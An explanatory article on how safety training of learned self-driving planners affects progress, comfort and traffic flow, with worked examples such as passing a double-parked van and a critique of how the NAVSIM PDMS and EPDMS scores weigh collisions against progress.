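# Making learned driving planners more cautious: what it costs in progress, comfort and traffic flow

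## What a learned driving planner is and how it is made more cautious

A learned driving planner is a neural network that chooses an automated car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It learns its behaviour from data, mostly recordings of people driving. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the older design, in which engineers built detection, prediction and planning as separate modules with hand-written interfaces between them. That structure often failed in rare or complicated scenes. Learned planners are now in commercial use. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, develops its driving software together with a simulator and a "critic" that grades the driving, and all three are built on one large neural network (*Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving*, 2025).

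A planner trained only to copy human drivers drives fairly well but still crashes too often, so developers usually train it further to avoid collisions and other violations. This extra training can also make the car drive more slowly, brake more, or stand in the road while a queue builds up behind it.

### What goes in and what comes out

A planner needs information about the car's surroundings, its motion and its destination. In the benchmark that *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced, the input consists of recent frames from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation goal. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the car has eight cameras, which together cover all directions, and five lidar sensors. Other planners work without images. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues,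 2022), a Waymo study, gave its planner the state of every nearby vehicle, points along the road layout, the traffic lights and the route.

A learned planner usually outputs a trajectory, a list of places where the car should be at given times. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes a NAVSIM trajectory as eight points half a second apart, covering four seconds. The spacing of the points also sets the speed, since points close together mean slow driving. A separate controller then chooses the steering and acceleration that carry the car along them. Some networks output steering, throttle and brake directly, but Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) find in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that trajectories have become the dominant choice. One reason is that a program can check a trajectory for collisions, road edges and harsh braking before the car follows it. The output format also sets limits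 that training cannot remove. The planner in *AXE* (2026) picks from a fixed list of 8,192 trajectories from recorded driving, so it cannot make a tight U-turn.

### Learning from human driving

Imitation learning is the first stage. For each recorded scene, the network produces a trajectory, and the training program measures its distance from the human driver's trajectory and adjusts the network to reduce it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a weakness of this measure is that two trajectories can be equally far from the human one even when one is smooth and the other includes hard braking for no reason.

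The same goes for collisions. Suppose the human driver passed a parked car with 80 centimetres to spare. The error calculation doesn't include the parked car, so a plan that passes 60 centimetres farther from the car than the human did has the same error as one that passes 60 centimetres closer, even though the first leaves a gap of 1.4 metres and the second leaves 20 centimetres.

This matters in practice. In *ReCogDrive* (2025), a planner that had learned by imitation stayed close to the expert's paths and still frequently collided or left the road. Lu and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco and then counted the ten-second test segments in which the car hit something or left the road. Plain imitation failed in 4.4% of all segments, and in 9.7% of the segments that a separate model had rated as the most dangerous 1%. (Other road users in this simulation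 replayed their recorded movements, so some of these crashes involve cars that would have braked in reality.)

Recordings also contain few examples of recovering from an error, because people rarely drift towards the kerb and correct themselves. A small error in the planner's own driving can therefore grow until the car is in a position that never appeared in the training data. Guan and colleagues still regard imitation as necessary, because there are many ordinary driving logs but few trials of dangerous situations.

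### Three ways of training a planner further

Fine-tuning trains a finished planner further towards a new objective, here safety. The three common forms differ in the feedback the network gets. Each often includes a penalty for differing too much from the original planner, so that the network keeps its general ability to drive.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the planner tries a manoeuvre in simulation, a program gives the outcome a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, see RL's main advantage over imitation as training for long-run results rather than resemblance to a recording. *ReCogDrive* samples several trajectories for one scene, simulates each, and scores them on collisions, staying on the road and other measures. Most of the recent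 driving work compares plans within such a group, using a method called GRPO. *ReCogDrive*'s simulator is non-reactive, meaning that the traffic moves but doesn't respond to the car, because a fully interactive simulator is hard to build. Waymo (2026) likens such a replay to stepping into a video. Yang and colleagues note that RL also cannot reinforce a manoeuvre the planner never tries. *SilentWAM* (2026), whose reward covers collisions, road edges and progress, generates trial plans by stretching or shrinking the current plan, typically by about 8%. If the current plan is to stand still behind an obstacle, this method produces no trial plan that moves.

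Instead of the numerical reward, preference training uses pairs of trajectories for the same scene, one labelled better than the other, and shifts the network towards the better one and away from the worse. The results depend heavily on the choice of pairs. The network learns little from a pair that contrasts good driving with a wild swerve, so *DriveDPO* (2025) looks for rejected trajectories that run close to the human path but score badly on safety, like the plan with 20 centimetres to spare. Other researchers take their pairs from moments when a human had to take over from the software. The network can also learn preferences that nobody intended. If the safer trajectory is nearly always the slower one too, the network can't separate the two properties and will learn slowness along with safety.

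Training on corrected examples stays closest to imitation. The planner drives in simulation until its own mistakes get it into trouble, a teacher supplies the trajectory it should have followed, and the network learns from that as it did from recordings of human driving. In *OPTED* (2026), the teacher is another network, trained by RL on an exact map with the position of every object, which the camera-based student lacks. The method raised the driving scores of two planners by factors of 1.6 and 9.5 and needed about a thousandth of the simulator time of direct RL. *Lao Siji* (2026) fine-tuned the network of a production driver-assistance system that had 2.5 to 3.8 times as many sideways failures as front collisions. The corrections therefore dealt only with the car's sideways path, and without them most of the gain disappeared. So a planner can become safer through training that doesn't correct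 its speed. Guan and colleagues warn that a teacher with perfect knowledge can set examples that the student cannot follow, and that a slightly more conservative teacher may work better.

### Three meanings of "conservative"

Engineers call a planner conservative when it commits fewer violations, such as collisions or running red lights, when it keeps larger margins from everything around it, or when it drives more slowly. Larger margins and lower speed are ways to reduce violations, but either can fail to do so.

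*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses rules that require more clearance around pedestrians and parked vehicles the faster the car is moving. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the required clearance is 0.5 metres plus 0.1 metres for every metre per second of speed. A car at 10 metres per second then needs 1.5 metres of clearance, and a car at 3 metres per second needs 0.8. A planner can satisfy this rule by moving over or by slowing down, but the same rule set includes a minimum speed, which the car breaks if it slows down too much.

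Slowing down can also cause a crash. Lu and colleagues show a planner, trained by RL alone, that slowed inside an intersection and was hit from behind. They also sorted 40 failures from each of two other planners. Another road user ran into the car in 15 of the 40 failures for the planner that combined imitation with a safety reward, compared with 6 of the 40 for the planner that only imitated. The replayed cars could not react, which inflates the figure, but slowing unexpectedly on a real street carries the same kind of risk.

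### Passing a double-parked van

A delivery van is double-parked on a street with one lane in each direction, blocking half of the car's lane. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) works through almost the same scene for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Their planner followed a written list of ranked rules rather than a trained network, so the conflict is easy to see.

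| What the car does | Violations | Margin to the van | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops behind the van and waits | Stays in lane, but may obstruct traffic | Depends on where it stops | Zero |
| Squeezes past within its lane | None, if nobody steps out | Small | Probably low |
| Crosses the centre line to pass | Crosses the line, which may be illegal | Large | Close to normal |

The planner crossed the line and left plenty of room around the stationary vehicle when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when the two rules were swapped. Neither setting seems reckless. Waiting was the least preferred option under both rankings, because a rule against getting blocked ranked above the other two.

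The conflict also depends on the width of the street. In a similar scene in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), the double-parked vehicle leaves enough room, and the car passes it without leaving its lane.

Whether crossing the line is a violation depends on the place. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) explains that Britain's Highway Code lets a driver cross double white lines to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe. In the United States the rules can conflict. A Waymo product director told the Wall Street Journal that a driver should not cross a double yellow line but should not obstruct traffic either, and that Waymo's cars now go around a stopped delivery truck as a person would. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) also spoke to a passenger whose Waymo had once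 waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

Squeezing past a stopped vehicle is also risky. In one scene shown by Lu and colleagues, an imitation-trained planner hits a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the planner with the added safety reward leaves enough clearance. Crossing the centre line to leave more room brings a risk from oncoming traffic. *DriveFoundry* (2026) includes a scene of this type, with a heavy vehicle, traffic cones and two workers at the roadside. It recommends passing with clearance if the opposite side is free and the workers stay out of the way, and waiting otherwise. A gap that looked wide enough can suddenly become too narrow if an oncoming car moves towards the middle of the road.

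A planner is usefully conservative if it waits for such a car and then goes when the road clears. Until then, it looks exactly the same as a planner that waits because it has learned to stop behind anything stationary.

### What caution may cost

Three costs come up again and again. The car may lose progress, meaning that it covers less of its route in a given time. The ride may lose comfort through hard braking, swerving and jerky acceleration. And the street may lose throughput, the number of vehicles that get along it in an hour, which is a cost to people who never chose to ride in the car. (How to measure progress and comfort is a problem of its own.)

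All three appear in Axios' account of a robotaxi trip, *What you can expect from a driverless Waymo ride* (2026). The car drove at or a little under the speed limit and stopped abruptly a couple of times for pedestrians, and Waymo acknowledged that its cars' submissive driving sometimes causes major disruption. Early Waymos also lost a few seconds whenever they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, because they let the other driver go first, as Bindley recalled in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

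Caution does not always worsen progress, comfort and traffic flow together. A car that stops gently behind the van makes no progress, but its passenger is comfortable. Some discomfort also has little to do with caution. *AXE* selects trajectories without any comfort criterion, and this alone can make the ride less smooth than a human driver's.

A cautious planner's delays may be inherent in safer driving, or they may be a fault of training. If traffic fills the oncoming lane and the gap beside the van is too narrow, waiting is the only safe plan, and any equally safe planner will lose the same time. But if the car still waits when the oncoming lane is empty, training is at fault, because a faster plan would have been just as safe.

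An average over thousands of scenes mixes both cases. Lu and colleagues trained two planners on the hardest tenth of their data, one by imitation alone and one with an added safety reward. The reward cut failures in the most dangerous scenes from 5.8% to 2.6%, but the distance covered fell from 98% of the human driver's to 88%. That drop may reflect the reward's design rather than a necessary trade-off with safety. The reward measured only the distance to other vehicles and to the road edge, so a car parked well clear of both would have earned the highest possible score, and only the imitation part trained it to move. Some of the slowness may also come before any safety training. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026), the planner already made little progress after imitation learning, and a reward that put safety first kept it that way.

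## Finding out why caution costs progress in a given planner

When a planner loses progress after safety training, the remedy depends on the cause. The car's sensors may not detect far enough ahead for it to go faster. They may detect other road users clearly, but the car may predict their movements poorly. Or the planner itself may be at fault, as when it waits behind a double-parked van even though the oncoming lane is empty. Further training can correct a fault in the planner, but it can't give the sensors a view of the road hidden by a parked van.

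### How far the car can see

At a minimum, a car should be able to stop within the stretch of road that it can see to be clear. Call its speed v and the length of that stretch d. If an obstacle appears at the far end, the car covers a distance v·t during the delay t before its brakes act, and then v²/(2a) while it slows at a steady rate a. It stops in time if

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d.

Solving this for v gives the highest speed that satisfies it:

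v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − a·t.

Suppose the sight distance is 20 metres, the delay is half a second and the car brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. The square root is then 12.8 and a·t is 2, so the limit is 10.8 metres per second, or about 39 km/h. With 30 metres of sight, the limit rises to about 49 km/h. The extra ten metres save nearly two seconds on every 100 metres driven at the limit, and the car can still stop within its sight distance.

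| Sight distance | Delay | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 39 km/h |
| 30 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 49 km/h |
| 40 m | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 58 km/h |
| 20 m | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 29 km/h |
| 20 m | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 29 km/h |

The last row adds a comfort limit. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (Elayan and Kontar, 2026) counts braking as uncomfortable when it stays above 2 m/s² for at least three frames of a recording. A planner that always had to be able to stop without exceeding that limit would drive 10 km/h slower. It can avoid most of this loss by relying on firmer braking for emergencies, which the passenger feels only if something appears.

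The formula assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If a car is approaching in the same lane, both vehicles have to stop within the visible stretch, so each has only part of it. The sight distance can also become very short near the double-parked van, since a pedestrian may step out from behind it a few metres ahead. With a sight distance of 5 metres, the limit is 17 km/h. A planner that passes the van at that speed is driving as fast as it safely can with that view, and more training can't make a faster pass equally safe. Moving over earlier might, because more of the area behind the van is then visible.

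A developer can calculate the speed that visibility allows in each scene and compare it with the planner's speed. If the planner drives at 15 km/h where visibility allows 39 km/h, something other than limited visibility is slowing it down.

### What the other road users will do

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a robot that has to cross a crowd. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, its planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours, although there is usually a way through. Trautman and Krause called this the "freezing robot" problem.

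*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) gives two explanations. One is that uncertainty grows too fast. The planner predicts each person's movement separately, and the further ahead it predicts, the larger the area where each person might be, until together these areas cover the floor. If this were the whole problem, better predictions would solve it.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that even perfect predictions of where each person will walk would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. The planner treats the predicted paths as fixed and looks for a route between them, ignoring the fact that people make room for one another. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so the best remaining route gets longer or passes closer to somebody, and with enough people no acceptable route is left. Uncertainty about the paths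 makes this worse. Even when the crowd isn't dense, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder will send the robot all the way round them, although they would have moved apart to let it through.

The obvious fix is to predict how people will respond to each plan the robot might follow. Trautman warns that assuming everybody will give way makes the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. His method predicts the paths of the robot and the people together, with each adjusting a little. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations eventually outweigh the expectation that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

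Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, where a robot had to travel six metres through a university cafeteria crowd at lunchtime. They collected 488 runs with several planners and human operators. A run counted as unsafe if the robot came within a metre of someone, neither of them was doing anything to avoid a collision, and the operator had to stop the robot. With a planner that predicted people separately, 63% of 126 runs were unsafe, compared with 19% of 108 runs with the cooperative planner. A third planner, which moved straight ahead only when the way was clear, was always safe but made no progress once there were more than 0.55 people per square metre.

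The planner without cooperation was therefore both overcautious and unsafe. It tended to creep along the walls to keep away from people, but the robot didn't steer precisely enough to do this safely. An operator stayed within a few metres throughout, which probably affected how the crowd behaved, but this was true for every planner.

The same thing happens when a car has to merge. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) simulated a car joining a road from a ramp while another vehicle approached. They made the other vehicle more cooperative in some runs than in others. They also changed how the planner used its predictions and kept the rest of it the same.

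| What the planner predicts | Time to merge | Runs with a collision, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles' paths, ignoring its own plan | 11.5 s | 2 |
| Their response to its previous plan | 7.8 s | 5 |
| Their single most likely response to each possible plan | 7.5 s | 4 |
| Several responses to each plan, with fixed probabilities | 9.1 s | 3 |
| Several responses to each plan, with probabilities that change as the plan unfolds | 8.3 s | 0 |

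The car was slow when its planner ignored how it influences other drivers. When the planner assumed too readily that they would yield, the car was fast but crashed more often. The full method had no crashes and was over three seconds faster than the planner that ignored this influence, partly because it can edge forward and check whether the other driver slows down.

The gain in speed is convincing, but the gain in safety is less so, because a planner with a true collision rate as high as 14% has about a 5% chance of recording no collisions in 20 runs. In a second scene, where the car had to merge into an occupied lane, the full method succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 37.5% for the planner that ignored interaction. Those percentages are possible with 16 runs but not with the stated 20.

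Modelling interaction also helps only where the car has to negotiate with other vehicles. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) tested a planner whose predictions of other vehicles depend on what the car intends to do. Removing this dependence lowered progress by 6.1 points in 30 lane-change scenes, with no collisions either way, but didn't change progress on a broader set of difficult scenes.

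Replacing only the predictions and checking whether the car gets farther is a useful diagnosis, but the result depends on the simulator. If the simulated drivers make room more willingly than real ones, a planner that relies on their cooperation will look better than it is.

### Caution in unfamiliar scenes

A planner may also be uncertain because its training data contain few similar scenes. The usual precaution used to be a large safety margin everywhere, which also slows the car in ordinary traffic. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early planner that becomes more cautious as its own uncertainty grows.

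Their planner uses several neural networks to predict how other vehicles will move, each trained on a different random resampling of the same data. The networks' predictions are largely similar in familiar scenes but differ in rare ones. At each step the planner evaluates ten options: nine paths with different speeds and sideways positions, plus a full stop. It scores each option under each network's predictions and chooses the option whose lowest score is highest. This is usually an efficient path when the predictions are similar, but often the full stop when one network predicts that another vehicle will swerve into the way.

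Zhou and colleagues tested the planner on an unprotected left turn in the CARLA driving simulator. They created 300 versions of the scene, gave the planner plenty of training data for some and little or none for others, and ran each version 50 times.

| Planner | Runs without a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the option with the best expected result | 96.6% | 4.95 m/s |
| Always avoids everywhere the others could possibly reach | 100% | 1.02 m/s |
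| Varies its caution, 2 networks | 99.2% | 4.57 m/s |
| Varies its caution, 5 networks | 100% | 3.95 m/s |
| Varies its caution, 20 networks | 100% | 3.19 m/s |

With five networks, the adaptive planner was nearly four times as fast as the most cautious planner, and neither collided. Planners with fixed, intermediate levels of caution traded speed for safety, and the adaptive planner outperformed them. This is good evidence against using the same margin everywhere. But adding more networks after the fifth reduced speed by another 19% with no measurable gain in safety. The planner always acts on the worst prediction, and more networks make it more likely that one of them predicts something alarming.

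The remaining loss of progress comes from the planner's uncertainty about which runs are dangerous. In the rare scenes, the adaptive planner averaged 1.57 m/s and the fastest planner 4.56 m/s, yet the fastest planner avoided a collision in about 94% of those runs. Most of the slowing down was therefore unnecessary in hindsight. More data on those scenes would let the planner identify the dangerous runs, whereas making it less cautious would bring back some of the crashes.

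The separate results for rare and ordinary scenes may be unreliable, though, because the published averages can't all come from the same division of the 300 scenes. They imply that rare scenes made up about 30% of the total for the adaptive planner and 89% for the most cautious one. The overall comparison doesn't depend on that division, but it comes from a single junction, and the test included scenes the planner had already learned from.

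### Moving along the frontier and towards it

Faults in the planner are harder to isolate, because there is no formula for how fast a perfect planner would have driven. Engineers instead use a safety-progress frontier, the set of achievable planners that no other achievable planner dominates. Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026) define dominance in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*. One planner dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective, here safety and progress, and strictly better on at least one.

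Here are three invented planners, tested on the same scenes:

| Planner | Violations per 1,000 scenes | Share of the human driver's distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 95% |
| B | 10 | 88% |
| C | 10 | 80% |

A and B are both on the frontier if nobody can build anything better. Moving along it from A to B halves the violations and lowers progress by 7 points. C is below the frontier because B is just as safe and gets farther. Suppose a developer starts with A, trains it for safety and ends up with C. Progress has fallen by 15 points, but only 7 of those were needed to halve the violations. The other 8 were lost through a fault, and a developer who then gets from C to B recovers them without making the planner less safe.

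Better sensors let the car drive faster at the same level of safety, which moves the whole achievable frontier. Better predictions also move it, if the comparison allows them. A planner can therefore be as good as its equipment permits and still be slower than it would be with a better camera.

*INTERACT* contains examples of both kinds of change. The planner starts from five possible manoeuvres, predicts how others would react to each, and then adjusts each manoeuvre to improve its score. A penalty keeps the adjusted plan close to the original manoeuvre, since the predicted reactions may otherwise no longer apply. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the penalty, the car made 4.0 points more progress on the difficult scenes but met the time-to-collision criterion 6.3 points less often. (Time-to-collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they carried on as they were.)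 This change traded safety for progress, as a move along the frontier does. Making the penalty five times as strong as normal left the planner worse off, because progress fell by 2.5 points and safety did not improve.

They also found a way to improve safety and progress together. The score that planners commonly use on this benchmark has large flat areas. For example, reversing earns the same progress score as standing still, and all collisions are penalised equally. A search that lands in a flat area has no indication of which way to go. Using a smoothly changing version of the score raised compliance with the time-to-collision criterion by 3.3 points and progress by 1.2 on the difficult scenes, and by 6.7 and 2.2 points in the lane changes. Comfort in the lane changes fell by 10 points. The old planner had been below the frontier for safety and progress because of how it scored its plans.

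Training can have the same kind of fault, and in the worst case it gets stuck on a planner that doesn't drive at all. To check for this, a developer can train or adjust several versions of the planner, run them through the same scenes and see whether any dominates the current one. If one does, part of the lost progress was avoidable. Finding none is less conclusive, because an untried version may be better.

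Researchers can check the frontier independently only in simple cases. Pathare and colleagues trained a simulated truck to balance safety, energy cost and the driver's time. On an empty road, they could calculate the cheapest constant speed, about 87 km/h, and the learned driving closely matched the calculated cost curves. In traffic it didn't match them, because a truck that keeps braking and changing lanes doesn't hold a constant speed. They excluded every version that collided, so their frontier shows the trade-off between energy and time but not between collisions and speed.

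### What recorded driving can show

Elayan and Kontar looked for the frontier in two sets of recordings of cars already on the road in Washington, D.C. One shows automated cars turning left at four city intersections, and the other shows cars with driver assistance on half a kilometre of motorway. They gave every moment three scores between 0 and 1 and looked for moments that no other moment dominated. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, qualified.

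Elayan and Kontar then measured "headroom", the distance between an ordinary moment and the frontier. The median headroom was 0.45 for what they call interaction, 0.19 for safety and 0.15 for efficiency. They conclude that automated cars rarely do well on all three objectives together, and that interaction has the most room for improvement.

The 0.23% is weak evidence about how well the cars drive. It implies about 18,700 moments, of which 43 were undominated. If that many moments each had three random, unrelated scores, about 55 would be undominated. (The expected number for n moments is the sum of Hᵢ/i for i from 1 to n, where Hᵢ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i.) The share also shrinks as the recording gets longer. With ten times as many random moments, about 82 would be undominated, or 0.04%. Real scores are related to each other, and so are neighbouring moments, so this isn't a precise test, but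 it does show that one should expect a tiny percentage however well the cars drive.

The names of the scores can also be misleading. "Efficiency" depends on how close the car is to the vehicle in front and how well it damps changes in speed for the vehicle behind. It doesn't include the distance covered, so a car crawling close behind a lorry can score well. "Interaction" is the absence of jerky movement and hard braking, which most people would call comfort. The safety score falls when other road users are unusually close, but the efficiency score rises when the vehicle in front is close, so some of the conflict between the two comes from their definitions. When there was no vehicle in front or behind, Elayan and Kontar filled in the missing score from similar moments.

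The more basic problem is that the moments come from different situations. A car on a clear stretch of motorway can easily score higher on all three measures than a car that brakes for a pedestrian, and so dominate it, even though the second car may have done exactly the right thing. Headroom still counts the difference as room for improvement. The frontier in the planner comparison doesn't have this problem, because every planner faces the same situations.

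Recordings are still useful for deciding which moments to examine. About three quarters of the cars exceeded a common comfort threshold for jerk at some point, and the longest gaps to the vehicle ahead were mostly at the city intersections. A developer could rebuild those moments in simulation and run other planners through them to find out whether a car had left a long gap for a reason, which the recordings alone can't show.

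## Choosing measures of safety, progress and comfort

Developers need measures of safety and progress before they can say that one planner dominates another, and passengers would also want a measure of comfort. Researchers usually combine these measures into one score. Any such score fixes how much extra progress would offset a collision, but this trade-off is easy to miss because it follows from the weights.

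### NAVSIM's overall score

The most common score in recent work is PDMS, from the NAVSIM benchmark. The planner sees one recorded scene and outputs a four-second trajectory. A non-reactive simulator drives the car along it, and a program then calculates

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, though papers print the results as percentages.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
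|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | 0 after hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist; ½ after hitting an object such as a traffic cone; otherwise 1 |
| DAC | Drivable-area compliance | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area; otherwise 1 |
| EP | Ego progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what a safe reference planner manages |
| TTC | Time-to-collision | 0 if the car ever comes within 0.9 seconds of a crash at its current speed and heading; otherwise 1 |
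| C | Comfort | 0 if acceleration, jerk or turning ever exceeds a fixed limit; otherwise 1 |

*NAVSIM* counts the car as at fault if it hits anything stationary, hits anything with its front, or has a sideways collision at an intersection or while straddling two lanes. It doesn't count the car as at fault when another vehicle hits it from behind. If a planner slowed down for no reason inside an intersection and was hit from behind, as one of Waymo's test planners was, its NC score would not drop.

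EP is the distance the learned planner covers divided by the distance that the search of a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, achieves without a collision or leaving the road. The result is capped at 1. PDM-Closed is given the exact position of every object and tests five speeds, from 10% to 100% of the speed limit, along the lane centre and one metre to either side. If it covers less than five metres in the four seconds, the ratio means little, and *FlowR2A* explains that EP is then set to 1.

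This matters for the double-parked van, which blocks half the lane, up to the centre. The reference planner can move over by at most one metre, which leaves no clearance if the car is two metres wide. Once the car is close behind the van, the reference planner probably waits too. A learned planner that waits beside an empty oncoming lane then gets the full progress score.

Human drivers in *NAVSIM* have an EP of 87.5, a C of 99.9 and 100 for everything else. The formula gives them (5 × 87.5 + 5 × 100 + 2 × 99.9) / 12 = 94.8, which matches the published PDMS. Their EP means that they cover about an eighth less distance than the reference planner. A planner that copied them perfectly would also score 87.5 for progress, so an EP below 100 is not a sign of excessive caution. *FlowR2A*, at 90.1, gets farther than the human drivers do.

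### Why the published averages do not multiply

For most planners, the same calculation does not reproduce the published PDMS. One of NAVSIM's baselines keeps its current speed and heading. It has an NC of 68.0, a DAC of 57.8, an EP of 19.4, a TTC of 50.0 and a C of 100. The formula gives 17.9 for those averages, but the baseline's published PDMS is 20.6.

Applying the formula to average subscores generally gives the wrong result, because the program applies it to each scene and averages afterwards. Suppose a car runs off the road and hits a parked vehicle in one scene, then drives perfectly in another. NC and DAC both average 50%, so their product is 25%. But the scenes score 0% and 100%, so the real average is 50%. Violations tend to occur in the same scenes, and multiplying the averages counts them twice. The calculation works for the human row because it contains no collisions or road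 departures, and the rest of the formula is an ordinary weighted average.

Both *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) and *S2Planner* (2026) warn against this shortcut, and the error can be as large as the effect being measured. *ReCogDrive* raised its PDMS from 86.8 to 89.6 with RL, a gain of 2.8 points. Multiplying its averages instead gives 83.9 before RL and 87.5 after, a gain of 3.6 points.

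Scores also vary by chance. *NAVSIM* trained one planner three times, changing only the random seed, and the PDMS was 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. EP ranged from 78.1 to 79.3. If safety training appears to lower EP by one point, a developer should train the planner several times with and without it before attributing the drop to the safety training.

### What a collision is worth

Suppose a planner hits another vehicle in one scene out of 100, and further training turns that scene into a good drive. The scene's score rises from 0 to about 0.95, the human average, so the average over all 100 scenes rises by 0.95 points. Raising EP by one point in every scene adds 5/12 of a point, or about 0.42. Preventing the collision is therefore worth

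0.95 / 0.42 ≈ 2.3 points of ego progress.

A hundred scenes last 400 seconds, and 2.3% of that is about nine seconds, so PDMS treats one collision as equal to roughly nine seconds of lost driving. If safety training prevents one collision but makes the car lose ten seconds over those scenes, the score goes down.

Nobody would choose a rate of one collision for every nine seconds saved for passengers on a real road, and a taxi company that openly accepted it would soon lose its permit. The victim may be a pedestrian, and NC doesn't distinguish a fatal collision from a scraped bumper.

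*FlowR2A* shows the rate at work. Its network generates 60 trajectories per scene, and a second network predicts their scores and picks one. Doubling the weight of TTC in that choice had these effects:

| Weight of TTC in the choice | NC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98.8 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Doubled | 99.0 | 96.8 | 89.0 | 92.8 |

The exchange rate explains this tie. Collisions no longer occur in 0.2% of scenes, which is worth about 0.5 points of EP. Another 0.6% of scenes no longer fail the TTC test, which is worth 0.6 points because TTC and EP have the same weight. The total, 1.1 points, equals the progress lost, though the published figures are rounded, so the match is partly luck. Anyone who looked only at the PDMS would think the two versions equally good, although one collides about a sixth less often.

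Developers often use PDMS or its parts as the reward in training, and the planner then learns the rate at which the score trades one goal against another. One could still defend PDMS as a tool for ranking research planners, with no claim that this rate is right. *NAVSIM* reports that the top three entries in its 2024 competition kept their places when the three weighted terms counted equally. This supports the ranking somewhat but hardly tests the rate, since equal weights only move it from 2.3 points to 2.9. Some of the simulated collisions would also not happen in reality, because a replayed car can't brake.

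Giving progress less weight doesn't solve the problem, because it also raises the score of a car that never moves. Let w be the share of progress in the weighted average, which is 5/12 in PDMS. A car that stands still throughout a scene hits nothing, stays on the road, passes the TTC test and is perfectly comfortable. It loses only w, so it scores 1 − w, or 58%. A collision loses nearly the whole score for the scene, so its penalty is about 1/w times that for standing still for four seconds. To make a collision count as much as a minute's delay, which is still a very light penalty, w has to fall to about 6%. A car that never moves then scores 94%, about the same as a human driver does under the present weights.

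No choice of w solves both problems. A developer has to report collisions and progress separately, or require a planner to make some minimum progress before its other results count.

### What the extended score adds

PDMS also ignores red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) added measures for traffic lights, lane keeping and a further kind of comfort, on the grounds that a planner trained on the original measures could still behave unsafely. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, rebuilt these measures for the second version of NAVSIM, with different weights and some different definitions. Both versions are called EPDMS, so results from different papers may not be comparable. The version in NAVSIM is

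EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16.

TLC is 0 if the car enters an area closed by a red light. DDC measures how far the car drives against the traffic within any one second, outside intersections. Two metres halves the score and six metres reduces it to zero. LK is 0 if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds. History comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC) replace C.

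Progress now has a 5/16 share, so preventing a collision in one scene out of 100 is worth 3.0 points of EP, or about twelve seconds. This is a little better than nine seconds, but the trade-off is similar.

Without a filter that Cao and colleagues added, the new rules would also penalise a planner for passing the van. The filter gives the planner full marks for any rule that the human driver in the recording also broke. Cao and colleagues cite briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle as a case where this is right. But the result depends on what one person happened to do. If the human driver waited, perhaps out of politeness or because they were looking for a house number, a planner that crosses the line at 5 metres per second loses half its score through DDC and can't get more than 50. A planner that waits gets at least 11/16, or 69, so waiting scores higher under EPDMS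 on that scene even if the oncoming lane is empty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that the filter will hide real mistakes because a human made them too.

Their main benchmark, navhard, runs each test in two stages. The planner first drives a recorded scene for four seconds. It then drives on from several positions where it might have ended up, using computer-generated camera images. The benchmark gives the most weight to the positions closest to the end of the first trajectory, then multiplies the scores from the two stages. (*CodeWAM* (2026) points out that the scores are multiplied scene by scene, so multiplying the published stage averages doesn't give the overall score here either.) For 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variation in results from a full closed-loop simulation, compared with 70% for a single stage.

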